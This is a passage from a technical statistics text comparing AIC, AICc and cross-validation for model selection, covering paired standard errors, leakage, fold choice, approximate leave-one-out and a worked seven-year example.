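When we choose between two models, the margin of error on their difference matters more than the margin on each one. Some observations are hard for any model to predict, and taking differences removes that shared variation.

For each observation *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the held-out log score of model A minus that of model B. Then

difference = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

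standard error = √*n* × standard deviation of the *d*ᵢ

Suppose there are 100 observations, and the *d*ᵢ average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Model A's total log score is then 5 higher than the other model's, with a standard error of 4. If each model's own log scores have a standard deviation of 1, each total has a standard error of 10, and a lead of 5 would look like noise to anyone who compared the totals without pairing. With pairing, the lead is 1.25 standard errors, and a normal approximation gives an 89% chance that A predicts better.

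That 89% is reliable only if the standard error is accurate. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, tested the calculation on pairs of nested regressions, with 2,000 simulated data sets for each setting and samples of 16 to 1,024 observations. It worked well when the models differed clearly and the sample was large, but badly when the sample was small, when the data contained an outlier that neither model allowed for, or when the two models made similar predictions.

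The trouble with similar models is clearest when the larger one has a single extra predictor with no real effect. Let *z* be the estimated coefficient of that predictor divided by its standard error. In a large sample, leave-one-out puts the larger model ahead by about *z*²/2 − 1. On new data, the larger model is behind by about *z*²/2, because the true coefficient is zero. The larger model therefore looks best in the samples where it predicts worst. Sivula and colleagues found this negative correlation in their simulations and proved, for a case of this kind, that the error in the estimated difference stays skewed however much data there is. The paired standard error is also too small here. It is about the absolute value of *z*, typically 0.67, while the error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 1.41.

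In such cases the two models predict almost equally well, because the larger one loses on average only half a unit of log score over the whole data set. The outliers are more serious: with one observation 20 standard deviations from its expected value, the estimated difference was biased and could have the wrong sign. Sivula and colleagues advise checking and improving the models before comparing them. They also regard the standard error as less reliable with fewer than about 100 observations, even when the models are sound.

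### Choosing what to leave out

Cross-validation assumes that the held-out cases relate to the fitting data in the same way as future cases will. Random folds satisfy this assumption if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them could stand in for a new one.

Leave-one-out cross-validation also fails on the data set with every row duplicated, as AIC did. Removing one row leaves its copy behind, so a method that looks up the most similar case would get a perfect score. Real data can have a weaker form of this problem. Suppose a study has ten blood-pressure readings from each of 50 patients. With random folds, most of a patient's readings stay in the fitting data, so cross-validation measures how well the model predicts another reading from a patient it has already been fitted to. If the model is meant for new patients, all of a patient's readings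 should be in the same fold.

Montcho, Rue and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process*, recommend choosing what to leave out based on the prediction task. For spatial data, this may be a block of neighbouring places. For forecasts, it is later observations, which leads to expanding-window evaluation. They study maps of events such as earthquakes, where an observation is hard to define. Deleting one earthquake still leaves the information that the area around it was otherwise quiet, so they leave out whole regions, including the empty parts.

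Grouped folds reduce the effective sample size. Sivula and colleagues expect the reliability of the standard error to depend on the number of groups when a model predicts all the cases in a group jointly. A thousand readings from 12 patients would then be more like a sample of 12 than of 1,000.

### Leakage

The held-out fold must not influence the model that predicts it. Such influence is called leakage, and analysts often cause it by accident when they perform some step on the full data set before dividing it.

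Cross-validation is especially misleading when the predictors have already been chosen using all the data. Suppose we have 50 observations and 5,000 candidate predictors, none of which is related to the outcome. By chance, the best of them will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the outcome. If we pick that predictor first and then cross-validate a regression on it, the squared error will be more than 20% lower than if we had predicted the mean. This improvement is entirely false, because we used the held-out observations to choose the predictor, and so the chance correlation is present in them too.

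The remedy is to repeat, inside each fold, every step that uses the data. This includes selecting predictors, filling in missing values, removing outliers and choosing a transformation after looking at a plot. Steps that use only the predictors, such as rescaling them to a common range, usually do less harm when done outside the folds than steps that use the outcomes, but repeating them takes little effort. Judgements an analyst made by eye can't be repeated this way, and the only clean test of them is on data the analyst had not seen.

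Pretrained forecasters, such as large language models, create leakage that no arrangement of folds can fix. A language model's training text may include reports of the outcomes it is later asked to forecast, and holding out a row of the analyst's table does not remove those reports from the model. A good score could then come from memorized outcomes, and the model might do much worse on events that have not happened yet.

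A safer test uses only outcomes that occurred after the model's training data ends. The model must also be unable to search for later information, and the cutoff date must move forward whenever the developer updates the model. Recording forecasts before the outcomes occur avoids these problems, but it takes longer and yields fewer test cases, so the margin of error is wider.

### Choosing among many models

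When many models are compared, the lowest cross-validation error is usually too low, for the same reason that the lowest AIC is. Suppose 20 models guess independently and at random on a yes-or-no question. Each has an expected accuracy of 50%, but on 50 held-out cases the best of them will get about 63% right on average.

Nested cross-validation, in the usual sense of the term, gives a fair estimate of accuracy when the analyst also uses cross-validation to choose the model. The outer loop sets aside each fold in turn. The inner loop runs ordinary cross-validation on the remaining data, chooses the model with the best score and refits it to all those data. The analyst then scores that model on the outer fold, which played no part in the choice. With 20 models and ten folds in each loop, this takes about 2,000 fits.

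In nested cross-validation, different outer folds may lead to different model choices, so the resulting error estimate describes the whole procedure of choosing and fitting. Nested cross-validation doesn't improve the choice itself. To improve it, some analysts use the one-standard-error rule, which selects the simplest model whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest.

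Burn's example of predicting the progression of diabetes in 442 patients shows how much the rule can change the choice of model. Burn used the lasso with ten predictors and measured the leave-one-out squared error relative to a model with no predictors. The error was lowest, at 0.501, with seven predictors, but it was 0.512 with six and 0.530 with four. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, the standard error of the lowest figure is about 0.034. The four-predictor model is within one standard error of the lowest figure, so the rule would choose it or something simpler. The rule favours simple models by design, since it uses the standard error of one model's score, which is generally larger than that of the paired difference. That makes sense if simplicity is valuable in itself, but it can reduce accuracy if prediction is the only aim.

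Sivula and colleagues advise against using cross-validation directly to choose from many models. They suggest starting from one reference model and looking for smaller models that predict nearly as well. When there are only a few candidates and none is clearly best, they prefer to average them, for example with weights based on held-out scores.

### Faster leave-one-out for Bayesian models

A Bayesian fit produces thousands of draws from the posterior, and repeating it for every observation can take days. Importance sampling avoids this by reweighting the draws from a single fit. The full posterior is proportional to the posterior without observation *i*, multiplied by the probability of that observation. Dividing by this probability therefore removes the observation's influence, and the estimate of its held-out probability is

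1 / (average over the draws of 1/*p*(*y*ᵢ | θ))

where θ stands for the parameter values in one draw. If a few draws make the observation look very unlikely, they dominate the average and the estimate becomes unstable. This happens with influential observations, for which leaving one out changes the fit considerably. Pareto smoothing replaces the largest weights with values from a fitted curve. It also yields a diagnostic, the Pareto *k̂*, which should be at most 0.7 for every observation.

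Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, ran importance sampling and other methods 100 times each on up to 37 combinations of models and data, many of them deliberately difficult. Importance sampling was accurate when every *k̂* was at most 0.7, but its estimates were often far too favourable when any *k̂* was higher. For one model of cockroach counts, it overestimated the total log score by 249, while its own estimate of the bias was about 10.

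They also found that refitting the model for every fold can fail, although most people treat its result as the correct answer. In one case the total was 78 too low. Refitting estimates the probability of the left-out observation by averaging over a finite number of draws. If the observation is far in the tail of the model's predictive distribution, only very rare draws give it a reasonable probability, and a typical run contains none of them. Smaller such errors add up when there are many folds.

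A bad result like this often indicates a bad model. For a Poisson model of the same cockroach counts, importance sampling and refitting both failed. With a negative binomial model, which allows the counts to vary more, every method came within about one unit of the correct total. Leaving out whole groups is harder than leaving out single observations because a group influences the fit more. Importance sampling overstated the log score by 7 to 340 in these cases. When Vehtari and Bockting averaged over each group's own parameters mathematically before reweighting, the bias fell to 0.38 or less in all but one case.

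They recommend starting with importance sampling and moving to slower methods only if the diagnostics give a warning. Even then, the slower methods may be unnecessary. If one model leads by 50 and the computation could be wrong by 3, more computing won't change the ranking.

### Approximate leave-one-out in high dimensions

For penalised regressions such as the lasso, the main shortcut is approximate leave-one-out. It starts from the full fit and takes one Newton step towards the fit without observation *i*. A Newton step approximates the function being minimised by a parabola and moves to the parabola's lowest point. With squared error and no penalty, the function is a parabola, so the step is exact and gives the leverage formula. Bellec (2025), in *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference*, points out that the method also avoids the bias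 of five- or ten-fold cross-validation, since it approximates fits to all but one observation.

The lasso adds a difficulty because it sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The approximation assumes that the same coefficients stay at zero when we remove an observation. This assumption is often false, but the approximation tends to work well in practice.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out*. They prove that when the number of predictors is proportional to the number of observations, relatively few coefficients switch between zero and nonzero. The expected gap between exact and approximate leave-one-out is then at most of order (log *n*)^1.5/√*n*. Leave-one-out itself misses the true prediction error by an amount of order 1/√*n*, so the approximation adds an error of about the same size, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

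An earlier bound for a similar problem shrank only as *n* to the power −1/24, so halving it would take about 17 million times as much data, compared with roughly four times as much for the new one. Bellec had already proved a rate close to the new one, but under stricter assumptions about the loss function or the noise. These results show how fast the error shrinks, but not how large it is in a particular data set.

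In Burn's experiments with 1,600 observations, 1,600 predictors and 50 real effects, exact leave-one-out for the lasso took an average of 236 seconds and the approximation took 0.16 seconds. The two methods selected models with the same average prediction error to three decimal places. In a smaller example, with 200 observations and 100 predictors, they chose slightly different amounts of shrinkage, limiting the coefficients' total size to 12% and 13% of its least-squares value.

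## A small data set scored by both methods

A made-up series of seven yearly values is enough to set AIC, AICc and cross-validation against one another. The values are 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The candidates are a straight line (*K* = 3: intercept, slope and error variance) and a quadratic curve (*K* = 4), both with independent normal errors. With *t* standing for the year minus 4, least squares gives

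line: 4.143 + 1.214*t*

curve: 3.762 + 1.214*t* + 0.095*t*²

### AIC and AICc

| Step | Line | Curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual sum of squares (RSS) | 1.571 | 0.810 |
| 7 × log(RSS/7) | −10.46 | −15.10 |
| 2*K* | 6 | 8 |
| **AIC** | **−4.46** | **−7.10** |
| Small-sample correction, 2*K*(*K* + 1)/(7 − *K* − 1) | 8 | 20 |
| **AICc** | **3.54** | **12.90** |

The curve scores better by 2.64 on AIC, but the line scores better by 9.36 on AICc. Software may give AIC values of 15.41 and 12.76 instead, because some packages keep the constant that the short formula drops, as the blog post *Facts and fallacies of the AIC* warns.

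The curve's RSS is 48% lower than the straight line's, which is enough for AIC to favour the curve but not for AICc. With seven observations, the extra coefficient has to cut the RSS by more than 25% to lower AIC. It has to cut it by more than 86% to lower AICc, because the correction rises from 8 for the line to 20 for the curve. If the true trend were a straight line, AIC would still choose the curve in 31% of samples of this size, about twice its large-sample rate. AICc would do so in 0.7%, which makes it stricter here than a significance test at the 1% level.

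The correction is the right size for what AICc estimates, though it looks excessive. *Selection of Regression Models under Linear Restrictions for Fixed and Random Designs* (Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff, 2020) gives the conditions under which AICc is exactly unbiased: normal errors, fixed predictor values and a candidate model that contains the true one. AICc corrects for the fitted variance being too low in small samples, and the paper's formulas show where the 20 comes from. With seven observations, the reciprocal of the fitted variance averages 2.33 times its true value for the line and 3.5 times for the curve.

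The correction would be even larger if neighboring years shared some of their error. Colorado State University's *AIC, AICc, QAIC, and AICc*, a software help page, uses an effective sample size in the formula in place of the usual *n*. If the seven values were equivalent to only six independent ones, the corrections would be 12 and 40.

### Leaving out one year at a time

The left-out errors in this table come from the leverage shortcut. Errors are actual minus predicted.

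| Year | Value | Line: error | Line: leverage | Line: left-out error | Curve: error | Curve: leverage | Curve: left-out error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.93 | 0.18 | −1.13 | −0.64 | 0.29 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.43 | −0.07 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
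| 6 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.26 | 0.76 | −1.10 |
| **Sum of squares** | | **1.571** | | **3.05** | **0.810** | | **2.69** |

Leave-one-out therefore favors the curve by 0.36, but that lead is much smaller than its paired standard error of 1.56, calculated from the seven differences in squared error. Seven observations are also far too few to make that standard error reliable.

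Year 7 nearly reversed the result. The curve misses the year 7 value by 0.26 when fitted to all seven points and by 1.10 when fitted without year 7. If the quadratic were true, the two end years would supply 54% of the curve's leave-one-out sum on average, because they have high leverage. In this sample, year 7 contributes 1.21 of the 2.69, but year 1 contributes only 0.01 because the curve fitted to the other six points happens to pass very close to its value. Year 3 contributes another 0.81.

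Replacing each leverage with the average leverage removes some of this luck. The average is the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations, here 2/7 for the line and 3/7 for the curve. This method, called generalized cross-validation, gives 3.08 for the line and 2.48 for the curve. It chooses the curve whenever the bend cuts the RSS by more than 36%, so it is a little stricter than AIC and much more lenient than AICc. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes generalized cross-validation and AIC as approximately equivalent when the ratio of coefficients to observations is small, but the ratios here, 0.29 and 0.43, are not small.

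These are yearly data, so leaving out year 3 lets the model use years 4 to 7 to predict it. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that this generally biases the score in short series when the predictors include past values of the series. The bias disappears if the predictors are unrelated to the errors at every date and the errors are unrelated to one another. The only predictor here is the calendar year, so this bias doesn't arise if the errors are independent.

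Lusompa assumes that a fit without one observation is about as accurate as the full fit, and says this should hold unless some observations have extremely high leverage. The curve's end points have leverage that high. If the quadratic were true, the expected squared error in predicting year 7 would be 4.2 times the error variance with year 7 left out of the fit, but 1.8 times for a new year 7 outcome predicted from all seven points. Leave-one-out therefore overstates the curve's prediction error at the ends, but the curve still had the better leave-one-out score.

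### Forecasting from earlier years only

Expanding-window evaluation fits each model to the data up to a date, scores its forecast of what comes next, then moves the date forward and repeats.

| Forecast | Fitted to | Actual | Line: forecast | Line: squared error | Curve: forecast | Curve: squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 6 | Years 1–5 | 7 | 5.8 | 1.44 | 6.8 | 0.04 |
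| Year 7 | Years 1–6 | 8 | 7.6 | 0.16 | 9.1 | 1.21 |
| **Sum** | | | | **1.60** | | **1.25** |

The curve predicts better again, but the test rests on only two errors per model, and each model had the smaller error once. The test also isn't independent of the leave-one-out test, because year 7 is the last year and forecasting it from the earlier years is the same calculation as leaving it out.

The result also depends heavily on which year we forecast first. If we also forecast year 5 from the first four values, the sums become 1.85 for the line and 1.81 for the curve, practically a tie. If we also forecast year 4 from the first three values, they become 3.63 for the line and 10.81 for the curve. A quadratic passes exactly through any three points, and this one turns downward and predicts 1 when the value is 4. That is an unfair test of a curve we intend to fit to seven points. But there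 is no obvious rule for which starting years are fair, and an analyst who tries several could get whichever answer they wanted.

The textbook section *12.7 Forecasting very short time series* recommends AICc for this situation, arguing that short series leave too little data to hold back for testing and that AICc can act as a proxy for the squared error of one-step forecasts. It reports that an automatic selection procedure, run on 144 series with fewer than 20 observations, chose a model with at most one coefficient for 127 of them. It also rejects the common rule that a forecasting model needs at least 30 observations, since how many are needed depends on the noise and the number of parameters to estimate. In our example, though, AICc and the squared error of one-step forecasts rank the models in opposite orders.

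### The same tests with the log score

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. AICc estimates a log score, while the two tests above used squared error, which ignores the uncertainty attached to each forecast. We can repeat both tests with the log score, using the error variance from the fit that produced each forecast (RSS divided by the number of points fitted). The table puts AIC and AICc on the same scale, as estimates of the total log score on seven new observations. Higher scores are better.

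| | Line | Curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIC | −7.7 | −6.4 |
| AICc | −11.7 | −16.4 |
| Leave-one-out, all seven years | −12.4 | −19.0 |
| Forecasts of years 6 and 7 | −5.0 | −6.6 |

The line now scores better in every comparison except the one using AIC, which has a large-sample penalty. The leave-one-out totals are fairly close to those from AICc.

Year 3 shows that the log score depends on a model's fitted error as well as the size of its miss. With year 3 left out, the other six values lie so near a quadratic that the curve's fitted error has a standard deviation of only 0.20. The curve misses year 3 by 0.90, or 4.6 standard deviations, and scores −9.8. The line misses by 1.13 but scores −7.0, because its fitted error has a larger standard deviation.

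The usual prediction interval for a regression corrects this overconfidence. It is wider than the fitted variance implies, because it uses Student's *t* distribution and allows for noise in the estimated coefficients and variance. If we score the left-out years with that distribution, the totals are −8.6 for the line and −8.3 for the curve, so the curve is very slightly ahead. AICc's result against the curve therefore applies to the curve with its maximum-likelihood error variance. Judging the curve that way is reasonable if someone will issue those forecasts. For a forecaster who only needs a central estimate, or who widens the intervals properly, the seven values hardly distinguish the two models, and the line's lead of 9.36 in AICc is misleading.

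### Year 8

The eighth value is 12. The line fitted to the first seven years forecast 9.0 and the curve 10.14, so both were too low and the curve was closer. Refitting to all eight points gives:

| | Line | Curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSS | 6.821 | 1.815 |
| AIC | 4.73 | −3.86 |
| Small-sample correction | 6 | 13.33 |
| AICc | 10.73 | 9.47 |
| Leave-one-out sum of squared errors | 16.26 | 6.76 |

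Every score now favors the curve, AIC by 8.59 and AICc by 1.26. AICc reversed partly because of the new value and partly because the sample is larger. With eight observations, AICc favors the curve if it cuts the line's RSS by more than 69%, down from 86% with seven, and the actual cut is 73%. The new value had to be well above both forecasts to change the result. Even if it had matched the curve's forecast of 10.14 exactly, AICc would still have favored the line by 0.86.

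One later value cannot show whether AIC and leave-one-out are better methods than AICc. We invented this value, and could just as easily have invented one below 9.57, which would have been closer to the line's forecast. Even if the true trend were a straight line, the curve's forecast of year 8 would be closer than the line's in 35% of samples, whatever the slope or the amount of noise. Svetunkov (2025) makes the same point about real series in *Rolling Origin*. When a forecaster tests only once, an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model beat a more appropriate one.

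A better forecast for year 8 also doesn't make the curve reliable for later years, as the census polynomials showed. When fitted to the original seven values, the line forecasts 17.5 for year 15 and the curve forecasts 28.6. None of the scores above tests a forecast more than one year ahead.

To compare the methods themselves, we need many data sets. Tian and colleagues simulated many regression data sets and found that AICc led to better predictions than criteria based on squared error, including cross-validation. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) simulated data sets of five observations from a Laplace distribution and used each method to choose between that and a normal distribution. Random guessing would choose the Laplace in 50% of trials. AIC chose it in 34%, leave-one-out cross-validation in 53%, and a new criterion that the paper proposes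 in 61%.

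## When the two methods agree

In the seven-year example, AIC estimated the curve's log score on new data at −6.4, while leave-one-out cross-validation estimated it at −19.0. But in large samples the two estimates converge. Stone (1977) showed why in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*.

### Stone's argument

In a model with one parameter, let θ̂ be the estimate from all *n* observations and θ̂₋ᵢ the estimate without observation *i*. Let *s*ᵢ be the slope of observation *i*'s log score at θ̂, which is how fast that score rises as the parameter increases.

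1. Leaving out observation *i* moves the estimate from θ̂ to θ̂₋ᵢ. A small move changes the observation's log score by the slope times the distance, so the leave-one-out log score is approximately

   maximised log-likelihood + sum of *s*ᵢ(θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂)

2. To find the distance, note that the slopes of all *n* observations add up to zero at θ̂, because the log-likelihood peaks there. Without observation *i*, the other slopes add up to −*s*ᵢ, so the peak must be somewhere else. If *V* is the curvature per observation, the new peak is at a distance of about −*s*ᵢ/(*nV*).
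3. Put this distance into the first formula. The log score of observation *i* falls by *s*ᵢ²/(*nV*), and the *n* falls add up to *J*/*V*, where *J* is the average squared slope. With several parameters, *V* and *J* are matrices and the total fall is the trace of *V*⁻¹*J*.
4. Now assume that the model is true. Then *J* equals *V*, and the trace is *K*, the number of parameters.

The leave-one-out log score is therefore about the maximised log-likelihood minus *K*, which is AIC divided by −2.

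Only the last step assumes that the model is true. Without that assumption, leave-one-out cross-validation matches Takeuchi's criterion, which uses the same trace. Stone doesn't mention Takeuchi, whose paper was published the year before.

A case that we can work out exactly shows the difference. Suppose a model says that the data are normal with variance 1, and we estimate only the mean. The leave-one-out log score is then lower than the maximised log-likelihood by

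*s*² × (*n* − ½)/(*n* − 1)

where *s*² is the sample variance. With 100 observations and a sample variance of 1, the penalty is 1.005, almost the same as AIC's penalty of 1. If the sample variance is 4, the model is wrong and leave-one-out subtracts 4.02, while AIC still subtracts 1. Leave-one-out is right here, because the optimism of this model equals the true variance.

A disagreement like this rarely changes which model wins in a large sample, because the wrong model's misfit is by then much larger.

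### What the result covers

Stone described the derivation as heuristic, and it depends on several conditions.

For the two methods to agree, the model must be fitted by maximum likelihood and scored with the log score. Fitting by maximum likelihood makes the slopes sum to zero in step 2, and scoring by the same function makes *s*ᵢ appear twice in step 3. If we score the forecasts by the money they lose, or fit the model with a lasso penalty, leave-one-out still works but need not match AIC. The log-likelihood must also be smooth with a single peak, which excludes the models with jumps and the singular models for which AIC's penalty fails.

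The observations must be independent draws from one process. The sample must also be large, because steps 1 and 2 drop terms that vanish only as *n* grows. The result applies to leaving out one observation at a time, since leaving out a fifth of the data changes the estimates much more.

Finally, the models must be fixed in advance. AIC's penalty may be too small after a search through subsets of predictors, as Reiss, Huang and colleagues warn in *Resampling-based information criteria for best-subset regression* (2012). Cross-validation can account for the search, so the two methods may differ considerably.

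The number of parameters must also stay small compared with the sample. *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) includes an example with grouped data, which we can put in terms of patients. Suppose we measure each of many patients twice, with error variance σ², and the patients' true means have a variance of 0.75σ². We can predict a patient's next reading from the overall mean or from that patient's own average. The patient's own average is better, because its error variance is 0.5σ², compared with about 0.75σ² for the overall mean. AIC chooses the patient's own average, but leave-one-out cross-validation chooses the overall mean, because setting one reading aside leaves only one other from that patient, with error variance σ². Adding patients doesn't make the methods agree, because each new patient adds another parameter.

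### Agreeing on the wrong model

Stone's note ends with a corollary about two nested models that are both true, so that the larger one has *q* unnecessary parameters. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from those parameters follows a chi-square distribution with *q* degrees of freedom in large samples. Both methods then subtract one unit for each extra parameter, so the larger model's lead is

½ × chi-square − *q*

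The larger model's lead averages −*q*/2, so the smaller model usually wins. But the lead stays random no matter how much data we collect. With one unnecessary parameter, the larger model wins 16% of the time, the same rate as with AIC alone. With five, it wins 7.5% of the time, and with ten, 2.9%.

The two methods also make these mistakes on the same samples. As the sample grows, the difference between their scores shrinks to zero but the chi-square term does not, so when chance favours the larger model under AIC, it also does so under leave-one-out cross-validation. If an analyst with a large sample runs both methods and both select the larger model, the second result therefore adds little to the first.

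### Fold size as a penalty

For linear regression, Shao gives a formula for how much harder cross-validation is on large models when it leaves out more data. Leaving out *d* of *n* observations at a time has the same effect in large samples as adding a cost for each coefficient of

*n*/(*n* − *d*) + 1

on the scale where AIC's cost is 2. Shao proves this only when *d* is nearly all of *n*, but we can check the average cost for other values.

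Suppose the model is true and has *p* coefficients, where *p* is small compared with *n*. When we fit it to *n* − *d* observations, its expected squared error on a held-out observation is about σ²(1 + *p*/(*n* − *d*)). When we fit it to all *n*, its average squared error on those data is σ²(1 − *p*/*n*). Multiplying the difference by *n*/σ² gives *p* times Shao's penalty, *n*/(*n* − *d*) + 1. The 1 corrects for the full fit matching some of the noise in its own data. The other term reflects the error in the estimated coefficients, which is greater when they are estimated from fewer observations.

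With *k* folds, *d* is *n*/*k* and the penalty is 2 + 1/(*k* − 1). Arlot and Lerasle (2012) reached the same value for estimating the shape of a distribution, a different problem, in *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation*. They proved that *k*-fold cross-validation equals the error on the fitting data plus an unbiased penalty multiplied by 1 + 1/(2(*k* − 1)). Doubling that factor gives 2 + 1/(*k* − 1).

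The table compares the formula with the exact average cost for a true model with 20 coefficients and normally distributed predictors.

| Method | Formula | Exact, 1,000 observations | Exact, 100 observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | about 2 | 2.02 | 2.28 |
| Ten folds | 2.11 | 2.14 | 2.45 |
| Five folds | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Two folds | 3 | 3.09 | 4.45 |

The formula's estimate is accurate with 50 observations per coefficient but too low with five. In both cases, going from leave-one-out to ten folds matters much less than going from five folds to two.

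It seems to follow that fewer folds give better protection against unnecessary parameters. With a single random division into folds, the opposite is true. Suppose the larger model has one useless predictor, and let *z* be its estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. In a large sample, *k*-fold cross-validation keeps the predictor if *z*² is greater than

*W* × (2*k* − 1)/(*k* − 1)²

where *W* is a chi-square variable with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. It measures how much the predictor's apparent effect varies from fold to fold. Since *W* averages *k* − 1, the cost averages 2 + 1/(*k* − 1), as Shao's formula says. But if the apparent effect happens to be similar in every fold, *W* is small and the predictor gets in cheaply. With two folds this happens often.

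| Method | Keeps a useless predictor, one division | Keeps it, average of many divisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 16% | 16% |
| Ten folds | 18% | 15% |
| Five folds | 21% | 13% |
| Two folds | 33% | 8% |

Averaging the scores over many random divisions removes the variation in *W* and leaves only the heavier average penalty. So someone who uses few folds because they want a small model should repeat cross-validation with new random divisions and average the scores.

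Arlot and Lerasle found a similar pattern in their setting. At least in some cases, the variance that matters for choosing between models was proportional to 1 + 4/(*k* − 1), which is 5 with two folds, 2 with five, 1.4 with ten and about 1 with leave-one-out. They suggest this explains the common advice to use five or ten folds, since more folds add computation but bring little further improvement.

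According to *V-fold cross-validation improved* (2008), the heavier average penalty keeps ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation from being the best method for prediction, even with large samples in an easy regression problem with a smooth curve and normal noise of constant variance. Prabir Burman had already proposed a correction in 1989. It adds the full fit's average error on the whole data set and subtracts the same quantity averaged over the *k* partial fits. In the linear model, this lowers the penalty per parameter by 1/(*k* − 1), back to 2. The correction needs only one more fit than ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation.

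We can also increase the penalty by leaving out most of the data. According to McLeod and Xu in *CVd*, a help page for the statistical software R, Shao recommends leaving out 73 of 100 observations at a time. This makes the penalty 4.7 per coefficient, close to BIC's penalty of 4.6, the logarithm of 100. Cross-validation can therefore be close to either AIC or BIC, depending on how much of the data it leaves out.

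### Mallows's *C*p, generalized cross-validation and WAIC

Several other criteria also agree with AIC or leave-one-out in large samples.

Mallows's *C*p applies to linear regression and is RSS/σ² − *n* + 2*p*. If the error variance σ² is known, *C*p differs from AIC only by a constant, as Stone pointed out, so the two rank models identically. In practice analysts estimate σ² from the largest model, and the rankings can then differ in small samples.

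Generalized cross-validation, which uses the average leverage, divides RSS/*n* by (1 − *p*/*n*)². Shao expands this factor as

1/(1 − *p*/*n*)² = 1 + 2*p*/(*n* − *p*) + (*p*/(*n* − *p*))²

The first two terms on the right give a squared-error version of AIC, and the last term is the difference between the two criteria. With 20 observations per coefficient, the middle term is 0.105 and the last is 0.003. With three coefficients for every ten observations, they are 0.86 and 0.18, and the criteria can disagree. In Shao's theory, exact leave-one-out needs the stricter condition that the highest leverage of any observation becomes small. A large sample with one extreme predictor value doesn't satisfy it.

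WAIC is the Bayesian counterpart of AIC. Watanabe showed in 2010 that it is equivalent in large samples to Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation, including for singular models. A short calculation shows why. Over the posterior, one observation's log probability has mean *M* and variance *v*. If *v* is small, the log of the average probability is about *M* + *v*/2, and the log of the held-out probability, from the importance-sampling formula, is about *M* − *v*/2. The difference is *v*, exactly what WAIC subtracts for that observation. For an influential observation, *v* is large, so the approximation is poor and WAIC can differ from leave-one-out.

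### How often they agree in simulations

Simulations can show how large a sample needs to be for the two methods to agree. In *Discrepancy-Based Model Selection Criteria Using Cross Validation*, Cavanaugh, Davies and Neath generated data from a regression with six predictors and normal errors. They compared 12 nested models with one to 12 predictors, so six of the 12 predictors were useless. They ran AIC, AICc and the leave-one-out log score on 1,000 samples of each size.

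They report how often each criterion chose too few predictors, the right six or too many, but not how often two criteria chose the same model. With 25 observations, AIC chose too many predictors in 582 samples and leave-one-out did so in 53, so the two must have chosen different models in at least 529. The last two columns give the highest rates of agreement that the totals allow.

| Observations | AIC right | AICc right | Leave-one-out right | AIC and leave-one-out agree, at most | AICc and leave-one-out agree, at most |
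| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 42% | 91% | 93% | 47% | 97% |
| 50 | 61% | 82% | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| 75 | 69% | 79% | 83% | 85% | 96% |

In samples of this size, leave-one-out behaves like AICc, while AIC differs from both. With 75 observations, about six for each coefficient of the largest model, AIC and leave-one-out do not yet agree as fully as Stone predicted.

As the sample grows, AIC selects the right model more often, while AICc and leave-one-out cross-validation select it less often. All three rates approach the same limit, which should be 73% if we apply Stone's half chi-square to six useless predictors added one at a time. AICc and leave-one-out do better than that in small samples because they penalise extra parameters more heavily there.

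Cavanaugh and colleagues found agreement at smaller sample sizes when they compared Mallows's *C*p with the leave-one-out sum of squared errors on the same kind of data. The two criteria must have disagreed in at least 10% of samples with 15 observations, and in at least 4% with 20. With 25 observations, each chose the right model 668 times and too many predictors 332 times.

Shao's simulations had 40 observations, an intercept and four possible predictors, and the criteria could choose any of the 31 possible subsets. He used four true models, with 1,000 samples each. The reported frequencies imply that AIC and leave-one-out disagreed in at least 1.5% to 8.5% of samples, depending on the true model. This minimum was highest for the smallest true model, which left more useless predictors to include. In that case, AIC found the true model 57% of the time and leave-one-out 48%. *C*p and generalized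 cross-validation had almost identical frequencies, at 59% each.

The same simulations show that the penalty per coefficient doesn't fully describe cross-validation in a sample of 40. Shao also left out 25 observations at a time, which makes the penalty 3.67, and compared this with a criterion whose penalty is the logarithm of 40, or 3.69. For the smallest true model, cross-validation chose correctly in 93% of samples and the other criterion in 80%.

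*Automated Constitutive Model Discovery by Pairing Sparse Regression Algorithms with Model Selection* (Urrea-Quintero, Anton and colleagues, 2025) uses 180 simulated measurements to try to recover known equations for the stretching of rubber-like materials. AIC and *k*-fold cross-validation each chose how many terms to keep, for every combination of four true equations, three noise levels and three search algorithms. They chose the same equation in 33 of the 36 cases. Twelve of those cases had no noise, which makes agreement easy, so 21 out of 24 is a fairer count. All three exceptions occurred at the highest noise level with the lasso or a close relative of it, and in each one cross-validation kept one term too many. With the third algorithm, which fits the chosen terms by ordinary least squares, AIC and cross-validation always agreed.

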